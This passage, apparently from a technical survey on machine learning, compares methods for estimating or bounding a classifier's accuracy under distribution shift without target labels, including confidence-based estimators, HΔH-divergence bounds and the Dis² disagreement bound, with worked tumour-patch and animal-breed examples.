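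In the animal example, suppose half of the new collection shows familiar breeds, on which accuracy and average confidence are both still 80%. The other half shows new breeds, on which accuracy is 30% but average confidence is 64%. Over the whole collection, accuracy is then 55% and average confidence is 72%, as stated above. Likewise, if 44% of the photographs of new breeds and 20% of those of familiar breeds fall below the ATC threshold, 32% of the whole collection does.

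Now let the share of new breeds vary. As it rises from zero to 100%, accuracy falls by 50 points, from 80% to 30%, while average confidence falls by only 16. Plotted against true accuracy, the average-confidence estimates lie on a straight line with slope 16/50, or 0.32:

$$\hat a = 80 - 0.32\,(80 - a_T).$$

The error is $0.68\,(80 - a_T)$, so it is proportional to the loss of accuracy. The line for ATC has a slope of 0.48, which is closer to the slope of 1 that would make every estimate right, but its error still grows as accuracy falls.

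Consider a benchmark of 20 such collections, most of them only mildly shifted. All figures below are percentages, with errors in points.

| Collections | Share of new breeds | True accuracy | Average confidence | Its error | ATC | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5 | 77.5 | 79.2 | +1.7 | 78.8 | +1.3 |
| 1 | 50 | 55 | 72 | +17 | 68 | +13 |
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 64 | +34 | 56 | +26 |

The MAE is 4.1 points for average confidence and 3.1 points for ATC, but every prediction from both methods is too high. Both predict an accuracy above 50% on the collection where the classifier is right less than a third of the time. The MAEs are low because 18 of the shifts are mild, and on those even predicting the unchanged source accuracy of 80% would be off by only 2.5 points.

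The same pattern appears in published tests, although real shifts don't divide the data so neatly. In scatter plots by Lu and colleagues, ATC predicted an error of about 10% for some shifts where the true error was close to 100%. These shifts came from a collection of object photographs in which the target images can show kinds of object absent from the source. Rosenfeld and Garg also found that overestimation grew as accuracy fell.

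Guillory and colleagues report only the size of the errors in their main comparisons, but for ImageNet-A the direction can be inferred from the size. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong. The networks' accuracy on it was on average 87 points lower than on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so it averaged at most 13%. Estimating accuracy from average confidence gave an MAE of 47.6 points. An estimate can be too low by at most the true accuracy, so underestimation can account for at most 13 of those points, and the rest must be overestimation. On a group of more natural shifts, where accuracy fell by 23 points on average, the MAE was 9.2 points.

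Average confidence also cannot fall below $1/k$ when there are $k$ classes, because the largest of $k$ probabilities that sum to one is at least $1/k$. With two classes, the estimated accuracy is therefore at least 50%, so if the true accuracy is 30%, the estimate is at least 20 points too high.

Lu and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Of all the ways to label the target inputs, the network's own predictions fit its probabilities best, and average confidence measures the fit to those predictions. They conclude that average confidence is a very optimistic method. This alone does not prove that the estimate is too high, because a network with 60% average confidence and 90% accuracy gives an estimate 30 points too low. The argument is conclusive only when the pseudo-label shift exceeds the error that average confidence predicts. In the tumour example with equal class proportions, average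 confidence predicts an error of 10%, but at least 30% of the predictions are wrong. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs, Lu and colleagues found that the calibration gap was larger where the pseudo-label shift was larger. They acknowledge that this relationship is empirical and unproven.

If the slope were the same for every shift, the estimate would be easy to correct. In the animal example, accuracy falls by 3.125 points for each point of confidence, so a drop of 8 points in confidence means a drop of 25 points in accuracy, and the corrected estimate is exactly 55%. The regression version of DoC is meant to make this correction. Guillory and colleagues fit a line relating drops in confidence to drops in accuracy on labelled shifts, mostly artificial corruptions, and apply it to new shifts. On their natural shifts, the regression lowered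 the MAE of DoC from 7.2 points to 5.0.

The fitted slope depends on which shifts the labelled data come from. Garg and colleagues fitted the regression on shifts that kept the same kinds of animal within each class, then tested it on photographs of new kinds. The regression reduced DoC's MAE from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC without regression had an MAE of 10.2. Guillory and colleagues saw little or no benefit for networks trained on similar corruptions. For those networks, the artificial corruptions were probably a poor guide to how confidence and accuracy change together on natural shifts.

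### When the estimates run low

A slope below one also produces underestimates if the target is easier than the source. If accuracy in the animal example rose to 90%, the line would predict 83.2%, which is 6.8 points too low. This could happen at a hospital whose slides are cleaner than those in the training data.

Some shifts may also lower confidence more than accuracy. Suppose a slight blur reduces the network's average confidence from 80% to 64% but its accuracy only to 78%. Average confidence and DoC are then 14 points too low. The regression that worked perfectly for new breeds converts the 16-point drop in confidence into a 50-point drop in accuracy, so it predicts 30%, which is 48 points too low.

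COT's accuracy estimate is too low when the class proportions change but the network still predicts well. In the tumour example, suppose that 80% of the new hospital's patches contain tumour and that the network's predictions are right 90% of the time. Average confidence is then exactly right, while COT still predicts 66%. Lu and colleagues found a milder case in CivilComments, a set of online comments whose class proportions differ between source and target. COTT overestimated the error there, with an MAE of 4.7 points, against 1.2 for COT without the threshold and 1.0 for DoC. Lu and colleagues say that they rarely saw overestimated errors elsewhere.

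A user who knows something about the shift can sometimes judge which way an estimate is likely to be wrong. New kinds of object within old classes are a reason to expect too high an estimate, and a change in class frequencies is a reason to distrust COT in particular. But the user can't tell which way the estimate is wrong from the unlabelled data alone. The new breeds and the slight blur both lower average confidence to 64% when they affect every photograph, but the true accuracy is 30% with the new breeds and 78% with the blur.

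### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods use the same outputs in a different way. Deng and colleagues stack the probability vectors of all $n$ target inputs into a matrix $P$ with one column for each of the $k$ classes. They compute scores that reflect confidence, dispersity (how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes), or both. The score that performed most consistently in their tests is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, divided by its largest possible value:

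$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}}.$$

With two classes, the score is 1 if every prediction has full confidence and the predictions divide equally between the classes. It falls to 0.71 if all predictions go to one class with full confidence, and to 0.5 if every input gets a probability of one half for each class. Average confidence would be 100% in both of the first two cases, so the nuclear norm can detect a problem that average confidence misses, a network that confidently assigns almost everything to one class. As with COT, a real change in class proportions can also look like a loss of accuracy, although Deng and colleagues found that the nuclear norm remained reliable when the imbalance was moderate.

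Deng and colleagues judge each score by $R^2$, which measures how closely the scores and the true accuracies follow a straight line over many test sets. It doesn't measure the direction of the errors or their size in points of accuracy. In the animal example, average confidence has an $R^2$ of 1, although it is up to 34 points too high. A nuclear norm of 0.71 likewise doesn't mean an accuracy of 71%, so to predict accuracy from such a score, a user still needs labelled shifts on which to fit the line.

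Pham and colleagues learn this conversion from many classifiers at once with a system called MetaEvaluator. It describes a shift by three distances between a classifier's internal representations of its training data and of the new data. A small neural network takes these distances and a short vector of numbers that characterises the classifier, and returns a predicted accuracy. They train the network on a pool of reference classifiers with known accuracies, using 30,000 labelled subsets of synthetic data. For a new classifier, they keep the network fixed and adjust only the vector, by running the classifier on some of the labelled subsets. This takes a minute or two, but the method requires labelled data from many shifts other than the one of interest, which the hospital in the earlier example does not have.

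On image classifiers outside the reference pool, MetaEvaluator had an MAE of 3.8 points, compared with 16.6 for DoC and 17.5 for ATC. MAE doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low. Pham and colleagues also plot predicted against true accuracies, and they report that ATC and DoC systematically overestimate accuracy. They describe MetaEvaluator's bias on harder shifts as "controlled", but don't state the direction of the bias or how often the predictions are too high.

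The clearest recent evidence on direction comes from radar. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, studied networks that distinguish ships, buoys and other targets from the echoes of the sea surface. Their data consist of 71 recordings made over three days in varying sea states. They trained a detector on each of eight recordings and tested each detector on the 70 others, which gave 560 predictions for each method. They compared average confidence, DoC and ATC with an estimator that has the same formula as COT. (The optimal-transport estimator that Leest and colleagues tested is a different method, which pairs new inputs with old ones.)

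Zang and colleagues were concerned that many easy recordings would hide large errors on the few hard ones, so they grouped the recordings by true error rate, computed the MAE within each group and averaged these MAEs with equal weight. On the 20 invented animal collections, with each table row as a group, this balanced MAE is 17.6 points for average confidence, compared with an ordinary MAE of 4.1. On the two-class radar data, the balanced MAE was 32.2 points for average confidence, 31.5 for DoC and 27.1 for ATC, but 3.8 for the COT formula. With five classes, it rose to 38.3 points for average confidence and 9.5 for the COT formula.

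The balanced MAE still doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, but the scatter plots show that average confidence and ATC overestimated the detector's accuracy. Their estimated error rates were far below the true ones, especially where the detector did worst. Zang and colleagues describe the points for the COT formula as much closer to the diagonal, but don't report what share of them lay on either side.

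The advantage of the COT formula also depends on the class proportions, which Zang and colleagues assume vary little between recordings. This is plausible for a radar recording the same buoys for three days, but less so for one in a harbour where the traffic changes. They did not deliberately vary the proportions in any of their comparisons.

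## Bounds based on the distance between source and target

The estimators described so far don't guarantee that the true accuracy is at least as high as the estimate. An older line of theory provides bounds, which start from the classifier's source error and add an allowance for how far the target is from the source. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved the standard bound of this kind for two-class tasks in *A theory of learning from different domains*.

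### Source error, divergence and λ

The result concerns a class $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers, such as all networks with a given architecture. The disagreement $\epsilon_S(h,h')$ is the share of source inputs on which two classifiers $h$ and $h'$ differ, and $\epsilon_T(h,h')$ is the corresponding share of target inputs.

One could measure the distance between source and target by taking the set of inputs whose probability differs most between them. Ben-David and colleagues reject this measure for two reasons. Nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts differences that have no effect on the errors of any classifier in $\mathcal{H}$. They therefore consider only sets that classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can pick out. The H-divergence uses the inputs that a single classifier assigns to class 1, and the HΔH-divergence uses the inputs on which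 two classifiers disagree:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = \sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\left|\Pr_S[h(x)=1]-\Pr_T[h(x)=1]\right|,$$

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = \sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\left|\epsilon_S(h,h')-\epsilon_T(h,h')\right|.$$

Both run from 0 to 1. (Ben-David and colleagues multiply them by 2 and then halve the divergence in the bound.) Leaving aside the allowance for finite samples, every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

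$$\epsilon_T(h) \leq \epsilon_S(h) + d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\left[\epsilon_S(h')+\epsilon_T(h')\right].$$

The last term, λ, is the combined source and target error of $h^*$, the classifier for which that sum is smallest. The proof starts from the fact that if $h$ is wrong on a target input, either $h^*$ is wrong there too or the two disagree, so $\epsilon_T(h) \leq \epsilon_T(h^*) + \epsilon_T(h,h^*)$. Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most the divergence. On the source they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so $\epsilon_S(h,h^*) \leq \epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

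In a simple example, each tissue patch has one feature, its darkness, and $\mathcal{H}$ contains the classifiers that label a patch as tumour if its darkness exceeds some threshold. Two such classifiers disagree on exactly the patches between their thresholds. The darkness of source patches is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and those above 4 contain tumour. The classifier in use has a threshold of 6, so its source accuracy is 80%.

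Suppose first that the new hospital's patches are spread evenly from 2 to 12 and that those above 4 still contain tumour. Patches between 0 and 2 make up 20% of the source and none of the target, and no interval has a larger difference, so the HΔH-divergence is 0.2. A threshold of 4 classifies every patch correctly in both source and target, so λ is zero. The bound then gives an accuracy of at least 60%, and the true accuracy is 80%.

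Now suppose that all the new hospital's patches lie between 4 and 6, and the classifier gets every one wrong. This interval contains 20% of the source and 100% of the target, so the HΔH-divergence is 0.8 and the bound is an accuracy of at least 0%, which equals the true accuracy. The H-divergence is only 0.4, because the share of patches above any single threshold differs by at most 40 percentage points. Using it in the bound would give an accuracy of at least 40%, which is false. The bound needs the HΔH-divergence because the proof compares two classifiers, which disagree on the interval between their thresholds.

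The third term, λ, matters when the relation between darkness and tumour changes. For example, a classifier with its threshold at 4 is perfect on the source. The new patches again run from 2 to 12, but because of a darker stain only those above 7 contain tumour, so the classifier's true accuracy on them is 70%. Any threshold between 4 and 7 has a combined error of 30%, so λ is 0.3 and the full bound is an accuracy of at least 50%. Someone who assumed λ was zero would report an accuracy of at least 80% and could not detect the mistake from the unlabelled patches. Ben-David and colleagues accept this limitation and describe their bounds as relative to a benchmark classifier, not absolute.

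### Why the bound is usually vacuous

Suppose the new hospital's scanner gives every patch a faint blue tint that no source patch has. A class of networks rich enough to recognise tumours can probably also recognise the tint. It then contains one classifier that calls every patch normal and another that calls a patch tumour only if it is tinted. These two agree on every source patch and disagree on every target patch, so the HΔH-divergence is 1. The bound then guarantees an accuracy of only at least 0% for every classifier in the class, including one that ignores the tint and classifies every patch correctly at both hospitals.

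Rosenfeld and Garg draw a similar example in two dimensions. Circles and squares mark the two classes of source points, which a linear classifier has to separate. Triangles mark the target points, whose labels are unknown. One line separates all source points from all target points, so the H-divergence is 1. Two other linear classifiers disagree on every point of one distribution and on no point of the other, so the HΔH-divergence is also 1.

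They then use as the classifier the line that separates the circles from the squares by the widest margin. A contorted boundary could fit the source labels and disagree with this classifier on every target point, but they consider such a labelling unlikely. A straight boundary that fits the source labels can disagree with it on only about half the target points, which suggests an accuracy of at least about 50%. If the classifier were a different line, a simple boundary could disagree with it on every target point, and a bound of 0% would be reasonable. Their method, Dis², applies this reasoning to one fixed classifier and replaces λ with an explicit assumption.

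The bound can be uninformative even when source and target are not perfectly separable. Ben-David and colleagues show that, in the scaling used here, the H-divergence equals 1 minus the sum of the source and target error rates of the best classifier for telling the two apart. If that classifier mislabels 10% of source patches and 10% of target patches, the H-divergence is 0.8. The HΔH-divergence is at least as large whenever the class includes a constant classifier. With a source accuracy of 93%, the lower bound on target accuracy is therefore at most 13%, even if λ is zero.

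The divergence is also hard to compute. Finding the best pair of classifiers is intractable for most useful classes, so in practice one trains classifiers on a smooth surrogate loss. Any pair found this way gives only a lower bound on the divergence. If a better pair exists, the divergence is underestimated, so the resulting figure for accuracy is too high and may not be a valid bound.

The allowance for finite samples is also large, because it must hold for all pairs of classifiers at once. With $m$ unlabelled inputs from each distribution, Ben-David and colleagues add

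$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane, $d$ is 3. With 10,000 patches from each source and target and δ = 1%, the term is 32 percentage points. (Their own lemma on sampling justifies half of that.) For linear classifiers on 2,048 features, a typical number in an image network, $d$ is 2,049 and even the halved term exceeds 400 points.

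Using a smaller class of classifiers reduces the divergence and the sampling term, but λ grows if the class no longer contains a classifier that works well on both distributions. Domain-adversarial training, which the bound helped to motivate, has the same trade-off. It learns features in which source and target are hard to tell apart, which reduces the divergence measured on those features but can increase λ.

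*Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka, 2020) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Source and target points lie in separate parts of the plane, with slightly different class proportions, and a network compresses them into a single feature. A very flexible network can reduce the divergence to zero by placing each target class on top of the opposite source class. It then meets its training objective perfectly, but its target accuracy is 0%. A linear map matches the classes correctly, but leaves a small divergence because the class proportions differ. The flexible network has a large λ, which can't be detected from the unlabelled data.

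In one set of experiments, adding layers to the network's feature extractor first reduced the target error and then increased it. In one digit-recognition task, the deepest version's target error was 19.8% higher than the best version's. A small divergence after training is therefore weak evidence of high accuracy.

### Proxy risk: other classifiers in place of the labels

Chuang and colleagues also propose a way to predict accuracy without measuring the distance between the distributions. They compare the classifier with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of "check models", whose predictions stand in for the unknown target labels. The proxy risk is the highest rate at which any check model disagrees with the classifier on the target. By the same reasoning as in the first step of the earlier proof,

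$$\epsilon_T(h) \leq \sup_{h'\in\mathcal{P}}\epsilon_T(h,h') + \inf_{h'\in\mathcal{P}}\epsilon_T(h').$$

The first term is the proxy risk, which needs no labels. The second is the target error of the best check model, which does.

Suppose three check models disagree with the tumour classifier on 20%, 25% and 35% of the new hospital's patches. The proxy risk is the largest of these, 35%. If the check models' target errors are 10%, 15% and 30%, the classifier's error is at most 35% plus the smallest of them, 10%, so its accuracy is at least 55%. But the hospital doesn't know the check models' errors. If it uses the proxy risk alone, it predicts 65% accuracy, which may be too high or too low. Chuang and colleagues prove that the proxy risk differs from the true error by at most the target error of the worst check model, which is 30 percentage points here.

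Adding check models to $\mathcal{P}$ can only lower the second term and raise the first. Chuang and colleagues use domain-invariant classifiers, which combine low error on labelled source data with features that look alike on source and target. They assume that some such classifier works well on the target. Like the agreement methods described earlier, their method does not count mistakes that all the models share. The flexible network in their example shows that a domain-invariant classifier can be wrong on every target point.

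They tested the proxy risk as an estimate on product reviews, digits and photographs of objects, and reported that it was more accurate than earlier methods. Rosenfeld and Garg object that the bounds themselves cannot be computed in practice, partly because the check models' error is unknown. They add that even the estimate requires several approximations and many tuned settings, and that the procedure does not scale to modern deep networks. The proxy risk is the classifier's largest disagreement with any suitable check model, so a search that misses the model that disagrees most makes the predicted accuracy too high.

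### Bounds for covariate and concept shift

The bound in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* replaces λ with a direct measure of how much the labels change. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, develop and test it further. They use optimal transport to pair source inputs with nearby target inputs, and the bound has the form

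$$\epsilon_T(h) \leq \epsilon_S(h) + L_h L'_\ell\, S_{\text{Cov}} + L_\ell\, S_{\text{Cpt}}.$$

Here $S_{\text{Cov}}$ is the average distance between paired inputs, plus a small term that makes the pairing unique. $S_{\text{Cpt}}$ is the average difference between the label distributions of paired inputs. Unlike the usual pointwise definitions, $S_{\text{Cpt}}$ is defined even where source and target inputs do not overlap. The factors $L$ are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a quantity can change. $L_h$ limits how much the classifier's output changes per unit of distance between inputs, and the other two limit how fast the loss can change.

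For example, suppose each patch from the new hospital is 2 units darker than the source patch it is paired with, and the classifier's probability of tumour changes by at most 0.05 per unit. The probabilities for paired patches then differ by at most 0.10. If the average source error is 0.08 and 5% of the pairs have different labels, the bound on the target error is 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.23.

This error is the average absolute difference between the predicted probability and the label, not the share of wrong predictions. The smoothness conditions rule out counting wrong predictions, because the count jumps when a predicted class changes. With two classes, every wrong prediction has an absolute error of at least 0.5, so the share of wrong predictions is at most twice the average error. In the example, that share is at most 46%, so accuracy is at least 54%.

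The bound is "estimable" only from labelled samples of both distributions, because both versions estimate $S_{\text{Cpt}}$ by comparing the labels of paired source and target examples. Without target labels, the hospital can compute the source error and the distance between inputs, but not the term that replaced λ. If it has target labels, it can measure the accuracy directly, and the bound is then more useful for explaining how much of a loss of accuracy may come from different inputs and how much from different labels.

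The distance between inputs is also hard to estimate. In many dimensions, two samples from the same distribution lie far apart, so the usual estimate is much too large. The bound is then loose but still valid. Chen and Xia correct the estimate by splitting each sample in half and subtracting the distance between the two halves. The corrected estimate is more accurate but can be too low, so the resulting bound on error can also be too low.

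Both papers compare numerical bounds with measured errors. The 2025 version's only test is predicting the temperature at which mutated enzymes change state, using a network trained on one enzyme family and applied to 179 others. In 2026, Chen and Xia trained on 60 families and tested on 120. They also tested classifiers on handwritten digits whose colours change and on pictures of objects in different artistic styles. The bounds followed the test errors closely for the enzymes and the digits, but were looser for the pictures. Both papers describe the overall trend in their plots, but neither gives the share of cases in which the bound held.

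Chen and Xia also compare their bound with an earlier one. They can do this only on artificial data, because the earlier bound requires knowing the true labelling rules outside the region where each distribution has data. Their bound was tighter when the shift was large.

### Reweighting the source

Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, return to λ and try to remove the divergence instead. Their method, EPA, gives each labelled source example a weight so that chosen statistics of the weighted source equal those of the target. Of all the weights that achieve this, it uses those closest to equal weighting, which have the form

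$$w_i \propto \exp\left(\xi\cdot\Phi(x_i)\right),$$

where $\Phi(x_i)$ lists the chosen statistics for example $i$ and the vector $\xi$ is set so that the averages match. The classifier's error on the weighted source examples is the estimate of its target error. It differs from the true target error by at most the HΔH-divergence between the weighted source and the target, plus the λ for that pair of distributions.

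Weighting the source to match the wrong statistics of the target does little to tighten the bound. In one example, half the target inputs are at −2 and half at 2, while half the weighted source is at −1 and half at 1. Both means are zero, but classifiers with thresholds at −1.5 and 1.5 disagree on all of the weighted source and none of the target, so the divergence is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

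Amoukou and colleagues prove that the divergence is zero if every possible pattern of disagreement between two classifiers is a weighted sum of the matched statistics and a constant. For decision trees, this would require a separate statistic for every region that any tree could mark out, which is infeasible. They instead divide each feature and the model's output into ten bins and match the share of examples in each bin. This does not guarantee that the divergence is zero, and estimating λ still requires target labels.

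They therefore report estimates and their MAE, not numerical bounds. All the data are tables, such as census and health records, and the error is again the average absolute difference between probability and label. In a test on census data from different US states and years, EPA had an MAE of 5.5 points in cases where the model's error rose by 24 to 34 points, and three other reweighting methods had MAEs between 16.3 and 18.6 points.

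On 292 shifts made by splitting datasets on one feature, EPA detected 76.5% of those that increased the model's error. If detecting such a shift means estimating a higher error on the target than on the source, EPA overestimated the model's performance on the other 23.5% of these.

### The multiaccuracy benchmark

Reweighting can reduce the divergence and still make the bound worse. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, points out that it can increase λ by an arbitrary amount, and nobody can see this happen without target labels. He leaves the source data as they are and changes the quantity that the learner tries to make small. For a classifier $h$ and a class $\mathcal{F}$ of alternatives, the shift multiaccuracy error is

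$$\text{SMAE}(h) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\left(\epsilon_T(h,f)-\epsilon_S(f)\right).$$

It is large if some alternative has a low error on the source labels and disagrees with $h$ on much of the target. The definition uses only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Stavropoulos proves that

$$\epsilon_T(h) \leq \text{SMAE}(h)+\lambda.$$

To see why, let $f^*$ be the classifier that attains λ. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $f^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $f^*$ disagree on the target. By definition, that rate is at most SMAE plus the source error of $f^*$. The source and target errors of $f^*$ add up to λ.

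This bound has no separate term for the source error of $h$. Suppose nothing changes between the hospitals and the best classifier in the class has an error of 5%, so λ is 10%. The older bound then gives an accuracy of at least 85% for a classifier with that error. The new bound gives an accuracy of at least about 90% for a classifier trained to have an SMAE close to zero.

The SMAE-based bound and the HΔH-bound differ more in the blue tint example. Let $\mathcal{F}$ contain only the tumour classifier and two useless classifiers, "always normal" and "tumour if tinted". Half the patches at each hospital contain tumour. The tumour classifier has an accuracy of 93% on the source and 70% on the target, and it predicts tumour for half the target patches. Each useless classifier disagrees with it on 50% of the target patches but also has a source error of 50%, so SMAE is zero. The tumour classifier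 has the lowest combined source and target error in $\mathcal{F}$, so λ is 7% + 30% = 37%. The SMAE-based bound therefore guarantees a target accuracy of at least 63%, whereas the HΔH-bound is vacuous.

But this depends on $\mathcal{F}$ being very small. If $\mathcal{F}$ also contains a classifier that agrees with the tumour classifier on untinted patches and disagrees with it on tinted ones, SMAE rises to 93% and the bound is vacuous again. A class of large networks may well contain a classifier close to this one.

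Computing SMAE is also hard, because it requires a search over all of $\mathcal{F}$. Stavropoulos analyses learners that may return no classifier when they cannot certify a small SMAE. For linear classifiers on $d$ normally distributed source features, he proves that a broad family of algorithms needs a running time of at least $d$ raised to a power proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted SMAE. These results are theorems about error, sample size and running time, not numerical bounds checked against the measured accuracy of real classifiers. The hospital would still have to assume a value for λ to turn a small SMAE into an accuracy figure.

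## Computing a bound from disagreement between two classifiers

The distance-based bounds all contain a term, usually λ, that the hospital cannot compute without target labels. Dis², the method of Rosenfeld and Garg, replaces this term with an explicit assumption, so the hospital can compute the bound from data it already has. It trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the deployed classifier on source data and disagree with it on target data. The better the critic does both, the lower the bound on target accuracy.

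### The drop in accuracy as a disagreement

Let $h$ be the classifier in use and $y^*$ the true labelling rule, which gives every patch its correct class at the old hospitals and at the new one. The error of $h$ is then the rate at which it disagrees with $y^*$. The disagreement discrepancy of two classifiers is the rate at which they disagree on the target minus the rate at which they disagree on the source:

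$$\Delta(h,h') = \epsilon_T(h,h') - \epsilon_S(h,h').$$

It can be negative, and the order of the two classifiers doesn't matter. If one of them is the true rule, the discrepancy is the other's loss of accuracy between source and target, so

$$\epsilon_T(h) = \epsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h,y^*).$$

This holds for every classifier and every shift, because it only subtracts the source error and adds it back. $\Delta(h,y^*)$ was 22.9 percentage points for the pathology network in *WILDS*, for example.

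The hospital can measure $\epsilon_S(h)$ but not $\Delta(h,y^*)$, which depends on the target labels. For any other classifier $h'$, however, it can measure $\Delta(h,h')$ without target labels, by running both classifiers on the same patches and counting the differences. If it finds a critic whose discrepancy with $h$ is at least as large as that of the true rule, then

$$\epsilon_T(h) \leq \epsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h,h').$$

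If the critic's labels were correct, $h$'s accuracy would fall at least as much in the move to the new hospital as it actually does.

Dis² keeps $h$ fixed and searches only for a second classifier, whereas the HΔH-divergence is taken over all pairs of classifiers in a class. The discrepancy Dis² finds is therefore never larger than the HΔH-divergence of a class that contains both classifiers.

### What Dis² assumes

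Rosenfeld and Garg use only linear critics. A linear critic is a new last layer, which computes one score per class from the classifier's features or from its logits, while the rest of the network stays as it is. With two classes, a critic on 2,048 features has 4,098 adjustable numbers and a critic on the logits has six. Finding the best linear critic is intractable, so they train one by maximising a smooth, concave surrogate for the discrepancy measured on samples. They assume that the critic $h'$ found in this way satisfies

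$$\Delta(h,y^*) \leq \Delta(h,h').$$

Both sides refer to the full distributions, not to samples.

Rosenfeld and Garg's main argument is that nobody chose the true rule to make $h$ fail, whereas the critic is found by searching for labels that would make $h$ do much worse on the target than on the source. Even a simple critic should therefore usually imply at least as large a drop in accuracy as the true rule. In an earlier version of their paper, they framed this as a principle about simplicity. If every reasonably simple rule that roughly fits the source labels would give $h$ a low target error, they consider a low target error more likely than a very complex true rule.

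This argument makes it plausible that the true rule is not the worst possible rule, but the assumption is stronger, requiring the true rule to be no worse than the worst linear rule that training finds. If the true rule is linear in the features, the best linear critic meets this requirement, because the search includes the true rule. Otherwise, whether the assumption holds is an empirical question. Rosenfeld and Garg cite earlier evidence that linear classifiers on a network's features can perform well even under large shifts, which suggests that some linear rule comes close to the true one. The assumption needs to hold only for the classifier in use.

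The argument is weaker when someone has selected the target data to make classifiers fail, as with the photographs in ImageNet-A. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) altered target images to widen the gap between the Dis² bound and the true error, and concluded that the assumption may not always hold.

### How much freedom the critic has

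The bound depends on which critics the search may consider. If the only candidate were $h$ itself, the discrepancy would be zero, and the assumption would be that accuracy does not fall. If every function were a candidate and no target patch resembled a source patch, some critic would agree with $h$ on all the source data and disagree with it on all the target data, and the bound would be 0%.

Linear critics lie between these extremes, as the blue tint example shows. Suppose the features are a tumour score, which is positive when the classifier labels a patch as tumour, and a tint indicator, which is 1 for tinted patches and 0 for others. The classifier labels half the patches at each hospital as tumour. A linear critic can give the tint indicator a negative weight large enough to label every tinted patch as normal. It then agrees with the classifier on every source patch and disagrees on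 half the target patches, a discrepancy of 50%.

No linear critic does better here. To disagree on all the target patches and none of the source patches, the critic would have to predict tumour from a high score on untinted patches and normal tissue from a high score on tinted ones, which a weighted sum cannot do. With a source error of 7%, the lower bound on target accuracy is therefore 43%, before allowing for finite samples. The true accuracy in that example was 70%, and the HΔH-bound was 0%. A small neural network critic could reverse its predictions on tinted patches, which would make the Dis² bound 0% too.

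The logits are weighted sums of the features, so every linear critic on the logits is also a linear critic on the features, but the reverse is not true. The largest discrepancy on the logits is therefore the same as on the features or smaller. A smaller discrepancy gives a tighter bound but makes the assumption harder to satisfy.

For example, suppose a network gives huskies in the target the same logits as wolves in the source, and the two are equally common. A critic that receives only the logits must label them alike. It can disagree with the network about the huskies only by also disagreeing about the wolves, and the two effects cancel. The huskies therefore add nothing to the discrepancy, even if the network is wrong about all of them. A critic that receives the features could separate the two animals if their features differ.

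Both kinds of linear critic include $h$, since a critic can have the same last layer as $h$. The largest discrepancy is therefore never below zero, and a search that finds it never gives a bound above the source accuracy. If the new hospital's slides are easier to classify than the old ones, the Dis² bound will not reflect the improvement in accuracy.

### Applying the assumption to three drawings

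The earlier two-dimensional example of circles, squares and triangles comes from a set of three drawings. Two of them show different classifiers and several possible true boundaries. The table gives approximate values for three combinations. Neither classifier makes any errors on the source, and the bounds leave out the sampling term.

| Classifier | True boundary | Discrepancy of the true rule | Largest discrepancy of a linear critic | Bound on accuracy | True accuracy |
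|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest-margin line | Contorted, reverses every target prediction | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| Widest-margin line | Simple, reverses half of them | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| A different line | Simple, reverses every target prediction | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

The bound is 50 points too high for the contorted boundary, where the assumption is false, and equals the true accuracy for the simple boundary in the next row, where the assumption holds. Rosenfeld and Garg assume only that some straight boundary has at least as large a discrepancy as the true one, which need not be straight.

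In the last row, the assumption holds and a bound of 0% is correct. The two classifiers have the same source accuracy and are applied to the same target data, but one gets a bound of 50% and the other a bound of 0%. If the true boundary in the last row had matched the classifier's, the classifier's accuracy would have been 100% and the bound would still have been 0%, which is valid but useless.

### The theorem and its sampling term

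The hospital has only samples, so it must allow for measurement error. Let $n_S$ be the number of labelled source patches and $n_T$ the number of unlabelled target patches used for measurement, and let a hat mark a rate measured on them. Rosenfeld and Garg prove that, if the assumption holds, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\epsilon_T(h) \leq \hat\epsilon_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}}.$$

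The last term, the sampling term, is derived by writing the first two terms as one sum to which every patch contributes a small amount. A target patch contributes $1/n_T$ if the classifier and the critic disagree on it, and 0 otherwise. A source patch counts towards both the source error, which the formula adds, and the source disagreement, which it subtracts.

| Classifier on a source patch | Critic | Added for error | Subtracted for disagreement | Contribution |
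|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agrees | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Disagrees | 0 | $1/n_S$ | $-1/n_S$ |
| Wrong | Agrees | $1/n_S$ | 0 | $+1/n_S$ |
| Wrong | Disagrees | $1/n_S$ | $1/n_S$ | 0 |

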